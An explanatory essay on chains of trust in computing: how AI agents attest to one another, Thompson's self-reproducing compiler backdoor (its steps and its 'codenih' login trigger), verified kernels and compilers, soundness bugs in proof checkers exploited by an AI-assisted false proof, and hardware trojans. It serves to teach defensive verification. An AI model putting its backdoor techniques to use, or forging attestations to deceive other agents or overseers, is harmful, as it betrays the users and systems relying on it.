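# The regress of trust: from compilers to chip factories, and between AI agents

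## What a regress of trust is

A regress of trust is a sequence of checks in which each thing checked depends on a tool or maker that also needs checking. It can arise between AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as reading files, running other software, buying things and dealing with other agents. Suppose agent B tells agent A that B runs a certain program, P, which never passes on the data it receives. B could send the same message while running a different program, so A looks for proof. Each proof depends on some tool, machine or company that could be at fault. A can examine that too, but only with further tools that also need checking.

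Programmers recognized the problem in the 1970s, when they saw that a hidden flaw in the software they used to build other software could spread to everything built with it. Philosophers had been arguing more than two thousand years earlier about whether any belief can be completely justified, which raises the same problem.

### The links between two agents

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the exact form of B's claim, which is that a public program f ran on a public input x, and perhaps a secret input s, and produced the output r = f(x, s). To confirm this fully, A would have to check the program's source code, its binary, the compiler, the operating system, the processor, the factory that made the processor, and the tools A used for these checks.

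Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Rust. A trained person can read it, so if B publishes the source code of P, A can judge whether P does what B promises. An AI agent's source code determines only part of its behaviour, though. Much of the rest depends on the agent's language model and on the instructions and data that reach it. Training produces the model, a very large file of numbers that nobody can read the way one reads a program. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system for running agents on rented computers. Omega therefore records the identity of the agent's code, its models, the small add-on files that adapt those models, the software that coordinates the agents, and the user's inputs.

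The inputs belong on the list because altered inputs can make a certified program do something it shouldn't. Microsoft's Xbox console ran only certified games. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how attackers altered the saved data of one such game and used the game to start the Linux operating system, which the console would otherwise have refused to run. The game was still the certified one, so a check of its identity would have passed.

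A processor runs machine instructions, which are strings of numbers, rather than source code. The file that holds these instructions is the binary, and people can read it only slowly and with special tools. To find out which binary B has, A can use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. In *Proof-of-Guardrail*, a walled-off area of B's processor computes the fingerprint as the program loads and puts it in a document that A can verify. A can then tell which file ran, but not whether that file came from the source code A read. The fingerprinted program is a guardrail, which screens what an agent does. The developer's agent loads afterwards, so the fingerprint does not cover it.

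A compiler is the program that turns source code into a binary. A could compile P's source and compare the result with B's binary, but A would then depend on the compiler, which is also a binary that someone compiled, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler. Programmers like to write a compiler in the language it compiles, because they know that language and want its newest features. Once they have done so, they need a working compiler for the language to build the next one. Programmers call this bootstrapping. According to *What Bootstrapping does* in the Rust Compiler Development Guide, Rust's developers wrote the first Rust compiler in OCaml and abandoned it long ago, and building a modern Rust compiler now requires a slightly older one. In the guide's example, the build script downloads a prebuilt pre-release of version 1.86 and uses it to compile the source of version 1.87.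 The new compiler then compiles its own source again, and users receive the result of this second compilation. Compiler builds can also depend on other prebuilt binaries. According to Rust Blog's *Redesigning the Initial Bootstrap Sequence* (2025), builders of C++ compilers usually link in a prebuilt standard library instead of building it from source.

The default build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, has three stages, according to its manual page *Makefile Targets*. The compiler already on the machine builds GCC, the result builds GCC again, and that second result builds it a third time. A command then compares the last two products, which should match. A mismatch reveals a compiler that is working badly. But if every generation passes on a flaw in the same form, the two products will be identical and the comparison will not detect it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating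 system, showed in 1984 that a programmer can plant such a flaw on purpose.

The operating system starts programs, gives them memory and carries their messages to the network. Whoever controls it can run one program and report that it ran another. *VET Your Agent* (2025) criticizes the usual ways of establishing a program's identity, such as publishers' signatures and start-up checks, mainly because most of them assume the host computer is uncompromised and rely on it to report accurately. A malicious host can substitute programs, tamper with inputs or forge outputs.

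Below the operating system is the processor, the chip that carries out instructions. Many processors contain microcode, a small built-in program that breaks each machine instruction into simpler steps. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) warned that flaws are harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed flaw in microcode would be almost impossible to find. Many firms that design processors own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. Someone at the design firm or the foundry could add a malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan.

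A also has to trust the program that calculated the fingerprint, the one that compiled the source, and the computer that ran both. Each has its own source code, binary, compiler, operating system, processor and factory. The chain has become a tree, and its branches meet. For example, the software engineers use to design processors was itself compiled, and the compiler ran on a processor.

Published designs for checking agents cover only some of this list. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) allows an agent to run only if its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions match approved versions. The paper acknowledges that a full check would also measure the binary, the package of files around it and the host, and that its simulation measures none of these. The simulation also checks only when a request first arrives, so agents that the request reaches later go unchecked.

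B has the same problem with A. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that do not know each other, the two agents attest to each other. Each has a "kernel", a protected component that holds its private key and signs on its behalf, and the two kernels exchange challenges and signed replies. When both agents run on one computer, they share a single kernel. The exchange still looks mutual, but both agents depend on the same software, and neither can check it in any way the other can't.

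### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the system. In everyday speech "trusted" is praise, but here it only means that the system depends on the component. A bank's night guard who holds all the keys is trusted in this sense, even if he steals from the vault. A trustworthy component is one that deserves to be relied on.

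*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces how engineers came to distinguish "trusted" from "trustworthy" and later blurred the distinction. In the 1980s, trustworthy components were those that came with evidence that they would not fail, while trusted components were "those that can hurt you". The US Department of Defense used "trusted" in this sense in 1985 when it defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, both hardware and software, that together enforce its security policy. Engineers now use the term more loosely for all the hardware and software whose failure could break a system's security. A large TCB is therefore undesirable. Every link that A leaves unchecked belongs to the TCB of A's belief about B.

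The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, later used the phrase "root of trust" to mean a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Gollmann accepted this definition, since such a component is trusted in the old sense. He objected to the next step in the group's glossary, which uses roots of trust to describe how trustworthy the whole machine is. A reader can easily go from "we cannot detect its failure" to "we have reason to think it will not fail", but the definition gives no such reason.

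A component's trustworthiness can also differ from what the evidence suggests. A chip may be sound although nobody has examined it, or it may have a flaw despite many test reports. A can observe only evidence of trustworthiness, and gets that evidence through tools that A also trusts. Eventually A stops checking and relies on some component or party, which is the root of trust. A residual assumption is anything A's method still takes for granted after all its checking.

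### Three ways a chain of reasons can go

Philosophers call A's predicament Agrippa's trilemma, after a sceptic about whom little is known. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the Greek physician and philosopher Sextus Empiricus described five ways in which sceptics brought an opponent to suspend judgement, and three of them make up the trilemma. If someone is asked for the reason behind a claim, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on, the reasons either go on without end, return to the original claim, or stop at something the speaker simply assumes. The German philosopher Hans Albert called the problem the Münchhausen trilemma in 1968, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

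Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, illustrate a regress with a man who believes that there is a snake under his bed. He was told by his neighbour, who got a text message from the police, who heard it from the zoo's director, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Even if the man telephones all of them, he can still ask how the curator knows. A's inquiry about P has the same structure, with compilers and factories in place of the police and the zoo.

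Sextus objected to each way out. An endless series has no starting point. In a circle, each claim needs the other before it can support anything. If a claim is merely assumed, anyone may assume the opposite with equal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Skepticism* restates the argument as a set of premises leading to the conclusion that no belief is justified, and groups the modern replies by the premise each rejects.

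Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are supported by something other than beliefs, such as experience. Aristotle held a view of this kind because he thought the starting point of a proof cannot itself be proved. The encyclopedia also describes positism, the view that chains of justification end in posits. These are starting points we have to accept without justification, either because our society accepts them or because we could not begin to justify anything without them. Much of practical computing looks like positism. People rely on the chip in their laptop because everyone does and because they could not use a computer otherwise. The sceptic's reply to positism applies here too, since needing an assumption does not show that it is true.

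Coherentists defend something like the circle. They hold that a system of beliefs is justified by how well its parts fit together, so mutual support is not a defect. In the standard objection, two people, one reading and one swimming, exchange all their beliefs. Each set of beliefs fits together as well as before, but the reader now believes that he is swimming. The objection is a serious one for A and B, because an attacker who has taken over both agents, or the kernel they share, can make them agree perfectly and vouch for each other. Agreement between two parties is evidence only when something outside them makes false agreement unlikely.

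Infinitists accept the endless chain. Their position drew appreciable interest only in the early twenty-first century, according to *Infinitism in Epistemology* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When critics object that nobody can go through infinitely many reasons, infinitists reply that nobody needs to, so long as another reason is available whenever someone asks. That is little help to A, which has a limited time before it must either hand over the data or decline. The line of makers is finite, since somebody wrote the first compiler, but the checking has no natural end, because each inspection needs an instrument that must itself be checked.

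The comparison with philosophy fails in one respect, because Sextus could stop at arguing that certainty is out of reach, while A has to act. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that even the ancient sceptic would take his neighbour's word about the snake and act on it. A's checks will end at an assumption, but A can still compare assumptions by how likely each is to fail, who could make it fail, and whether anyone would notice.

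### Four kinds of stopping point

Technical methods for ending the regress rest on four kinds of assumptions: that someone has good intentions, that several parties are independent, that a mathematical claim is true, and that a physical law holds.

The most familiar option is to rely on good intentions, with A assuming that the company behind the compiler or the processor did not plant anything. Thompson suggested in the line under his title that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement that the software is clean. A must also assume that, when the company made the particular item A relies on, it was competent, had no saboteur on its staff, and was under no government order to cooperate in secret. Reputation, contracts and the threat of prosecution give some evidence, but they work poorly against a betrayal that nobody discovers.

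Relying on independence requires less trust. A need not believe that any one party is honest, only that the parties will not all fail in the same way or conspire. If compilers written by two unconnected teams lead to the same binary, a planted flaw would have to be present in both in matching form. If many people each hold a share of a dangerous secret, and the secret is useless unless all the shares survive, one person who destroys a share protects everyone. Suppose each of five parties independently has a one in ten chance of cheating. The chance that all five cheat is then one in 100,000. Now add a one in a hundred chance that a common cause, such as a shared supplier or employer, corrupts all of them at once. The overall risk rises about a thousandfold, to about one in a hundred. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, so adding a sixth party would hardly help. A should therefore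 investigate what the parties have in common.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures rest on mathematical assumptions rather than on anyone's character. They assume that certain calculations, such as finding two files with the same hash or forging a signature without the secret key, would take any attacker impossibly long. Nobody has proved these assumptions. The evidence for them is that capable people have tried for years to break the best methods and have failed. A discovery could suddenly overturn an assumption for every user, and the discoverer might keep it secret. The assumptions also cover only the mathematics, so the program that does the calculation still needs to be correct.

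No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Two devices 300 metres apart therefore cannot exchange signals before answering a question if both must answer in less time than that. This is true whether or not the people who built the devices were honest, and whatever is inside them. Some quantum methods use this limit, so their users have to trust the set-up instead of the devices. They must assume that the devices really are that far apart, that the clocks are right, and that nobody gave the devices the questions in advance.

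Most methods stop the regress by relying on more than one kind of assumption, and they are only as strong as the weakest one. When A accepts a signed fingerprint of B's program from B's processor, A relies on mathematics for the fingerprint and the signature. A also relies on the processor's maker to have built the chip as described and kept the signing keys secret. If the maker failed to do either, the mathematics cannot make up for it.

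## The compiler that copied its own backdoor, 1974 to 1984

Thompson got the idea for his planted flaw from the US Air Force. Karger and Schell (1974), both Air Force officers, reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* on an attempt to break into Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The Air Force wanted to know whether people cleared for Secret and people cleared for Top Secret could safely use the same Multics machine in the Pentagon. The officers found that Multics was better designed for security than other systems of the time but could not withstand a deliberate attack.

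They were especially interested in trap doors, now usually called backdoors, which are hidden entrances that an attacker leaves for later use. They thought the best place to hide one was in a program's binary, because people who read the source code would see nothing wrong. But recompiling the program from its source would replace the altered binary and remove the trap door. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the maker of Multics, to supply the source code so that staff could recompile it.

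A trap door in the compiler gets around this. Most of the Multics supervisor, the privileged core of the system, was written in the language PL/I. An attacker could alter the PL/I compiler to recognize a piece of the supervisor and add a trap door while compiling it. Because the compiler was also written in PL/I, the altered version could recognize its own source code and reinsert the alteration whenever someone recompiled it. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out, and said a foreign agent would think little of a cost several hundred times larger.

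Karger and Schell did not build the compiler trap door, but they tested whether a manufacturer would unknowingly ship a simpler one by hiding a harmless trap door in the copy of Multics that developers were working on at MIT. According to their *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. Nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, even though the report contained a hint. An audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, found it because it returned an odd error.

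Thompson built the compiler version for Unix and described it in October 1983 when he accepted the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He could not remember where he had read the idea, so he credited it to an "Unknown Air Force Document" in the lecture printed in 1984. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report, and he corrected the reference when a magazine reprinted the lecture in 1989.

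### Three steps

Programmers now call Thompson's method a trusting-trust attack. A build tool inserts a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself, while their source code stays clean. Russ Cox, who worked with Thompson on the programming language Go, explained the method and published the original code in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

The first step is to write a program that prints its own source code. The program can't simply contain its own text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end. Instead, it stores the text once and uses it twice. An English instruction can do the same thing: Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with a copy of it. Thompson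 pointed out that a self-printing program is easy for another program to write and can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else. He needed both properties later.

The second step uses the fact that a compiler's binary can contain information that is missing from its source code. C programmers write `\n` inside a piece of text to mean a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10. The C compiler needs that number, but its own source code, also written in C, defines `\n` only as `'\n'`. A compiler that does not yet support `\n` will reject this circular definition. So a programmer first writes 10 in its place, compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 10 with `'\n'`, because the installed compiler translates that to 10. The number is no longer in the source code, but each compiler's binary copies it into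 the next. Thompson's lecture used the vertical tab as its example, which has the number 11.

The third step uses the same method to add something harmful to the compiler. The attacker first alters the compiler so that it recognizes the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords, and produces a login program that accepts a secret password as well as the correct one. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source code would notice this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognize its own source code and put both alterations back in. To do this, the binary has to contain the text of both alterations, including the part that does the copying, which is why the attacker needs a self-printing program. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the binary and deletes the alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean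 source with the installed compiler produces another infected compiler.

### The original code

When Thompson gave a talk in California in March 2023, someone in the audience jokingly asked whether he still had a backdoor in every copy of Linux. He said no, but added that he still had the old code and nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox asked that September. Thompson sent him a file named nih.a, for "not invented here", which contains 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. An older copy has modification dates in June 1975. That copy had gone unnoticed on tapes that Dennis Ritchie, the other main creator of Unix, gave to an archivist in 1997.

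The first stage of the C compiler, the preprocessor, read source code line by line before the later stages translated it. Thompson added a function that examines each line. If the line is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, where login encrypts the password that a user has typed, the function appends more C code to it. The added code checks whether the user typed "codenih" and, if so, changes the stored values so that login accepts the password.

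The function recognizes the compiler's source code by looking for three lines in a particular order, using a counter to track which it has found. The first line is distinctive. The second, which begins the loop that reads the input, could occur in many programs, so the function reacts to it only after finding the first. The function inserts a call to itself after the second line and a call to another function after the third. That other function copies all the malicious source code onto the end of the file. The later stages of the compiler then translate the clean source and the malicious addition together. The preprocessor's output would reveal the addition, so Thompson made the code do nothing when a programmer asked to see that output.

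Cox ran the code on an emulator of the 1975 version of Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the infected one 12,918 bytes. When he used each to compile the compiler's original source code, it produced another compiler of its own size. He then installed the infected compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

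Two infected compilers differed in six bytes at first, because each binary contained the name of the file it came from. After one more round of compiling, they were identical. Such a pair would pass GCC's three-stage comparison.

Cox had expected the attack to need complicated program analysis in the compiler, and he was surprised that replacing lines of text was enough. He then wrote a version for the modern Go compiler. This backdoor alters source text as the compiler reads it, so a program that should print "hello, world" prints "backdoored!" instead. When the compiler reads its own source, the backdoor inserts itself again. Cox installed this compiler and removed his changes from the source, and version control showed no changes. He then recompiled the compiler from the clean source, and the backdoor was still there.

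The Go project's defence is that nobody has to build a Go compiler with itself. Anyone can start with version 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build version 1.5, use that to build 1.6, and so on up to the current version. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in a binary. The defence works against a backdoor that survives from one Go compiler to the next. But version 1.4 needs a C compiler, which has its own history, so the chain still starts with a binary that somebody has to trust.

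### How the infected compiler was lost

Thompson's compiler infected a real system at the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), a Bell Labs department that often used new software from Thompson's research group before its release. Douglas McIlroy, also at Bell Labs, recalled that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's computer and took a copy. Thompson said in 2023 that he had arranged for somebody to "steal" it and had then watched to see whether they found the backdoor.

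The usual story is that the backdoor was discovered because the compiler grew. In *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021), an email to a mailing list on Unix history, Thompson wrote that the PWB group recompiled the compiler twice and found it one byte larger each time. They experimented with it until they broke the part that copied itself, and Thompson was not sure they ever understood what it had been. The growth came from his own mistake, which added an extra zero byte each time the compiler copied its stored text. Cox notes that Unix at the time rounded the size of binaries up to an even number, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the code he sent Cox does not grow.

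Older accounts differ. In *Need trojan horse info*, Plotnick (1983) reposted two messages from November 1982, almost a year before the lecture. In one, Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted for several months, until someone copied a clean preprocessor from another system. In the other, John Mashey, who used one of the infected PWB systems, wrote that the clue was a name in the binary's list of functions that appeared nowhere in the source code. Mashey thought they would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had not put the extra code in a separate function. He also doubted that anyone would have worked out what had happened if Thompson had not left his files on the research computer.

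The accounts can be partly reconciled. Linderman (2021), replying to Thompson's email, recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names in the compiler, possibly because of the extra byte, and found the one that did not belong. If so, the compiler's growth made people suspicious and the name confirmed their suspicion. Mashey's message is much closer to the events than Thompson's email and comes from the group that had the infected compiler, so it is better evidence that someone at PWB eventually understood. But the accounts still differ on how the infection ended, and nobody seems to have kept the infected binary.

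In every version of the story Cox collected, the compiler went no further than PWB. According to one rumour, an infected login program reached a company outside Bell Labs and let in someone using the login name "kt". Cox rejects this because Thompson's code only adds a second password to existing accounts. In 1982 Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor, but he admitted to "considerable temptation", because the National Security Agency was getting its first copy of Unix at about that time.

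### Why the attack is hard to sustain

Other attacks of this kind could fail in the same ways the PWB compiler did. Each generation repeats a small copying mistake that would be harmless in an ordinary program, and the effects add up. The attack also depends on the exact wording of the source code it targets. If a programmer had rewritten the password line in login for an unrelated reason, the login backdoor would have stopped working. Thompson's code could not have infected the Unix released in June 1974, because that version's preprocessor handled only files that began with `#`, and the compiler's source file did not.

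The clues from the file size, the list of names and the clean preprocessor all came from software that Thompson had not altered. To hide the backdoor completely, he would also have had to infect the programs people use to inspect binaries, and make the compiler infect new copies of them. Shoppa, in *Viral Unix Compiler*, thought this would be far more complicated than the original attack. Each added target also gives the attack another way to break.

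This is only one case, however, and Thompson did not try as hard to hide his backdoor as a spy would. He left the files where colleagues could find them and gave the extra code its own name, mistakes that a careful attacker would avoid. Any attack of this kind that succeeded would also have gone undiscovered.

Thompson said that instead of the C compiler he could have picked any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader. A 2026 attack used strip, a tool that deletes names from finished binaries.

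### What follows from the demonstration

Thompson drew a moral from his compiler: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code. His subtitle makes a second, more cautious claim about trusting the people who wrote the software.

One working example is enough to prove the first claim, at least if "checking source code" means checking only source code. At PWB, the source code of both the compiler and login could be clean while the binaries contained a backdoor, so reading the source more carefully would not have helped.

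The second claim does not follow. "Reading the source is not enough" leads to "we must trust the authors" only if there is no other way to check, and the demonstration does not show that there is none. The infected binary was 2,194 bytes larger than the clean one and listed functions that were not in the source. Karger and Schell had already noted in 1974 that a bit-by-bit comparison could reveal a change in a binary. Another method, diverse double-compiling, compiles the compiler's source by way of a second, independent compiler and compares the results. These checks also need tools, but they let people rely on something other than the authors' good intentions.

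Trusting the people who wrote login would not have been enough. They had done nothing wrong, but if they had compiled it with Thompson's compiler and given the binary to a friend, they would have passed on a backdoor without knowing it was there. Relying on their honesty therefore means relying on everyone who made the tools they used, and the tools used to make those. Writing every program oneself would not be enough either, since some tool still has to turn the source code into a binary.

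Thompson ended his lecture by discussing the law. He thought breaking into a computer should carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the door is unlocked, and he criticized the press for making heroes of young hackers. A well-made compiler backdoor is hard to detect, so its author has little reason to fear either the law or the stigma.

According to Karger and Schell, the compiler example in their Air Force warning is why the US Department of Defense's highest security class required manufacturers to build new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. This rule makes it harder to tamper with the compiler once the control begins, but it gives no evidence that the compiler was clean at that point.

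## Shrinking and proving the part that must be trusted, from 1983

If A cannot examine everything that B depends on, engineers can try to reduce the amount that must be examined. The US Air Force paid for a plan to do this two years before Karger and Schell reported on Multics. Operating systems then contained 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code ran with full privileges, so a mistake in almost any part could expose everything on the machine. Anderson concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that nobody could check in practice that every path through such a system gave correct results.

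Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a record of what the user may do. If someone with a Secret clearance runs a program that tries to read a Top Secret file, the monitor blocks the attempt, whether the program is faulty or malicious. He set three conditions. Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through it, including the operating system's own, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. He thought some existing hardware would help, including the Honeywell machine that ran Multics, because its processor checked each memory access against a table of what the running program could use. Only the code that recorded permissions and managed those tables would then need a full examination.

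The US Department of Defense published a grading scheme for commercial computers based on this idea in 1983 and revised it in 1985. Engineers call it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It sorts systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). The Department of Defense (1985) wrote that in products at the high end of the scale, most components could be "completely untrusted", since the trusted computing base would contain any damage they did.

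In the middle of the scale, evaluators relied mostly on testing. The highest class, A1, was called "Verified Design". To reach it, a manufacturer had to write the security policy and the top-level design in a formal, mathematical language and show that the design obeyed the policy. An informal argument was enough to show that the code matched the design. The Orange Book left proof about the source code to future systems beyond A1.

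A small monitor is easier to read than a large operating system, but an infected compiler like Thompson's could still add a backdoor to it.

### Proving a kernel

In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof about the source code of a whole kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges. Their kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which handles only the essentials and can leave jobs such as running a printer or a disk to ordinary programs. It had about 8,700 lines of C. According to *seL4 verification*, an undated web summary, the proof took roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and about 20 person-years. Because a proof takes this much work, engineers have to shrink a component before they can prove anything about it.

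The team wrote an abstract specification, an exact description of how the kernel should respond to every request. They proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The proof covers all inputs, not only those someone chose to test. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write formal proofs, checked every step.

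The proof holds only under the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for one type of processor must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The processor must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write directly into memory, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that these devices are absent or well behaved. The team had to work out by hand which conditions the proof needed for virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs apart, and Isabelle could not have detected a missing condition.

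The 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler, which left room for Thompson's attack. The team later removed this assumption for some types of processor, using an automatic tool that proves the finished binary behaves as the C code specifies. If an infected compiler added a secret entrance to seL4, the binary would behave differently from the C code and the proof should fail. The tool works only with certain compiler settings, and it covers the kernel alone, so a login program running on seL4 would need its own proof. It also relies on two automatic logic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 project acknowledges give less assurance than Isabelle.

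### Proving a compiler

A verified compiler needs only one proof, which covers every program it compiles. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof in the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions. Roughly, the theorem is that the compiled program does nothing its source code rules out. Thompson's compiler could not satisfy this theorem, because the login program it compiled accepted a password that the source code rejects.

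However, the theorem is about the CompCert source written in Coq. To get a compiler they can run, the developers translate that source into another language, OCaml, and compile the result with an OCaml compiler that has no such proof. A compromised OCaml compiler could insert a backdoor into CompCert's binary even if CompCert's source and proof were correct.

CakeML's developers closed this gap. They wrote CakeML, a compiler for a language in the same family as OCaml, in its own language and proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL4. They then used HOL4 to derive the compiler's output for its own source code by logical inference, without running the source through an existing compiler. This gave them a string of machine instructions and a theorem that those instructions implement the compiler.

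CakeML still relies on a formal account of what its source language means, on a model of the processor, and on HOL4. HOL4 itself runs on compiled software, and an attacker who had corrupted that software could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. This would take more than the few lines of text Thompson replaced, though, because the false theorem would also have to pass every other checker that anyone tried on it.

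### The program that checks the proof

A proof assistant is a large program, so its designers try to make its correctness depend on a small core, called a kernel (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system). The method goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that LCF treated a theorem as a special type of data, and that the programming language allowed only the kernel's rules of inference to create data of that type. The rest of the system could search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, but had to use those rules to produce a theorem. A second safeguard is to export the finished proof and check it with a separate program written by other people.

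It therefore doesn't matter who finds a proof. Linux accepts small add-on programs in a format called BPF, which run inside its kernel and could do great damage there. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for add-ons that arrive with a proof certificate. It proves in Lean, another proof assistant, that the checker accepts a certificate only if no counterexample to the certified claim exists, and that a version written in a small subset of C does the same. The result still depends on trusting the program that prints this version as ordinary C, which then has to be compiled. B could likewise send A a program with a certificate, and A would not need to trust B or any tool B used to write the proof.

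Even a small kernel can contain bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as those that let someone prove a false statement. Logicians usually demonstrate one by proving "False", a statement that can never hold. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

Several soundness bugs were found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the 22 July release notes from Lean (2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

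A second bug, fixed on 28 July, did affect comparator. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, reproduces much of the developers' account of what went wrong. When a definition had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the kernel dropped the parameter while processing certain nested definitions and so never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and derive False.

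The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the dropped parameter, but a different bug made the old version wrongly accept the expression in that position. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported Lean's bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. The current nanoda would have rejected the proof, and Lean (2026) told users who might receive malicious proofs to upgrade both programs.

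The episode limits what A can conclude when two checkers agree. A dishonest prover can look for one bug in each and build a single proof that uses both. A second checker still makes this harder, but A cannot simply multiply the checkers' small chances of error. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list another, later soundness bug that affected comparator, along with several that did not.

Developers can also prove things about the checker itself. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro describes a Lean checker written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Because Lean is also a language for proofs, he could begin to verify the checker, and while doing so he found and fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel. He has verified only parts of the checker. The largest gap he reports in the theory concerns inductive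 definitions, which build complicated objects out of simpler ones. The July bug was in the kernel's handling of these definitions. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had carried over this part of the official kernel's design, so it did not provide an independent check there.

Proving a Lean checker correct in Lean is also circular, because if Lean could prove False, it could also prove that a faulty checker is correct. Such a proof is therefore good evidence against ordinary programming mistakes, but it cannot rule out a flaw in the system that checked it.

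Some proofs require trust in a compiler again. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) gives a Lean proof that 23 is the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two three-by-three matrices in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. The proof needs an enormous calculation, so it uses a Lean command that compiles the calculation and accepts the answer without having the kernel check it. This is at least a hundred times faster, but the result then depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. The paper reports a toy example in which the compiled library was older than the definitions it was meant to match, and Lean accepted a proof of False. A Thompson-style C compiler could be built to cause such a mismatch. The project also includes a second, slower proof that the kernel checks in full.

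### What the theorem says

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but people have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) says its own result is valuable only to the extent that the formal claim has its intended meaning. For example, Thompson's infected login satisfies a specification that login must admit every user who types the correct password. The specification also has to say that login admits nobody else, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing.

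Specifications can also leave out whole kinds of behaviour. One of the seL4 proofs shows that the kernel keeps one program's secrets from another, but only for the channels in the proof's model, which does not include timing. A program that learned a secret by measuring how long an operation took would not contradict the theorem. A would face the same difficulty in stating that P "never passes on the data it receives", because A would have to list every way data might leave.

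### The model and the chip

Proofs about hardware have begun to reach below the level of machine instructions. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small team's attempt to connect a specification to a chip's design. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the first design files. Chip designers usually describe circuits in a language called Verilog, and software then turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. For these later steps the team used a separate program, Yosys, to check that each description was equivalent to the previous one, because no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean.

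Each of these checks compares one description of a circuit with another, not with the physical chip that the factory makes. The seL4 team proved that if a processor behaves like their model, the kernel running on it behaves like the specification. But the processor in B's computer may not behave like the model. The factory may have made it badly or added a malicious circuit, or a cosmic ray may change a value in memory. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that machine.

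Testing gives some evidence about the chip but cannot cover every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years, so a circuit that gave a wrong answer for a single secret pair would almost certainly pass any test people could finish.

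## Checking one compiler with another, 2005 to 2009

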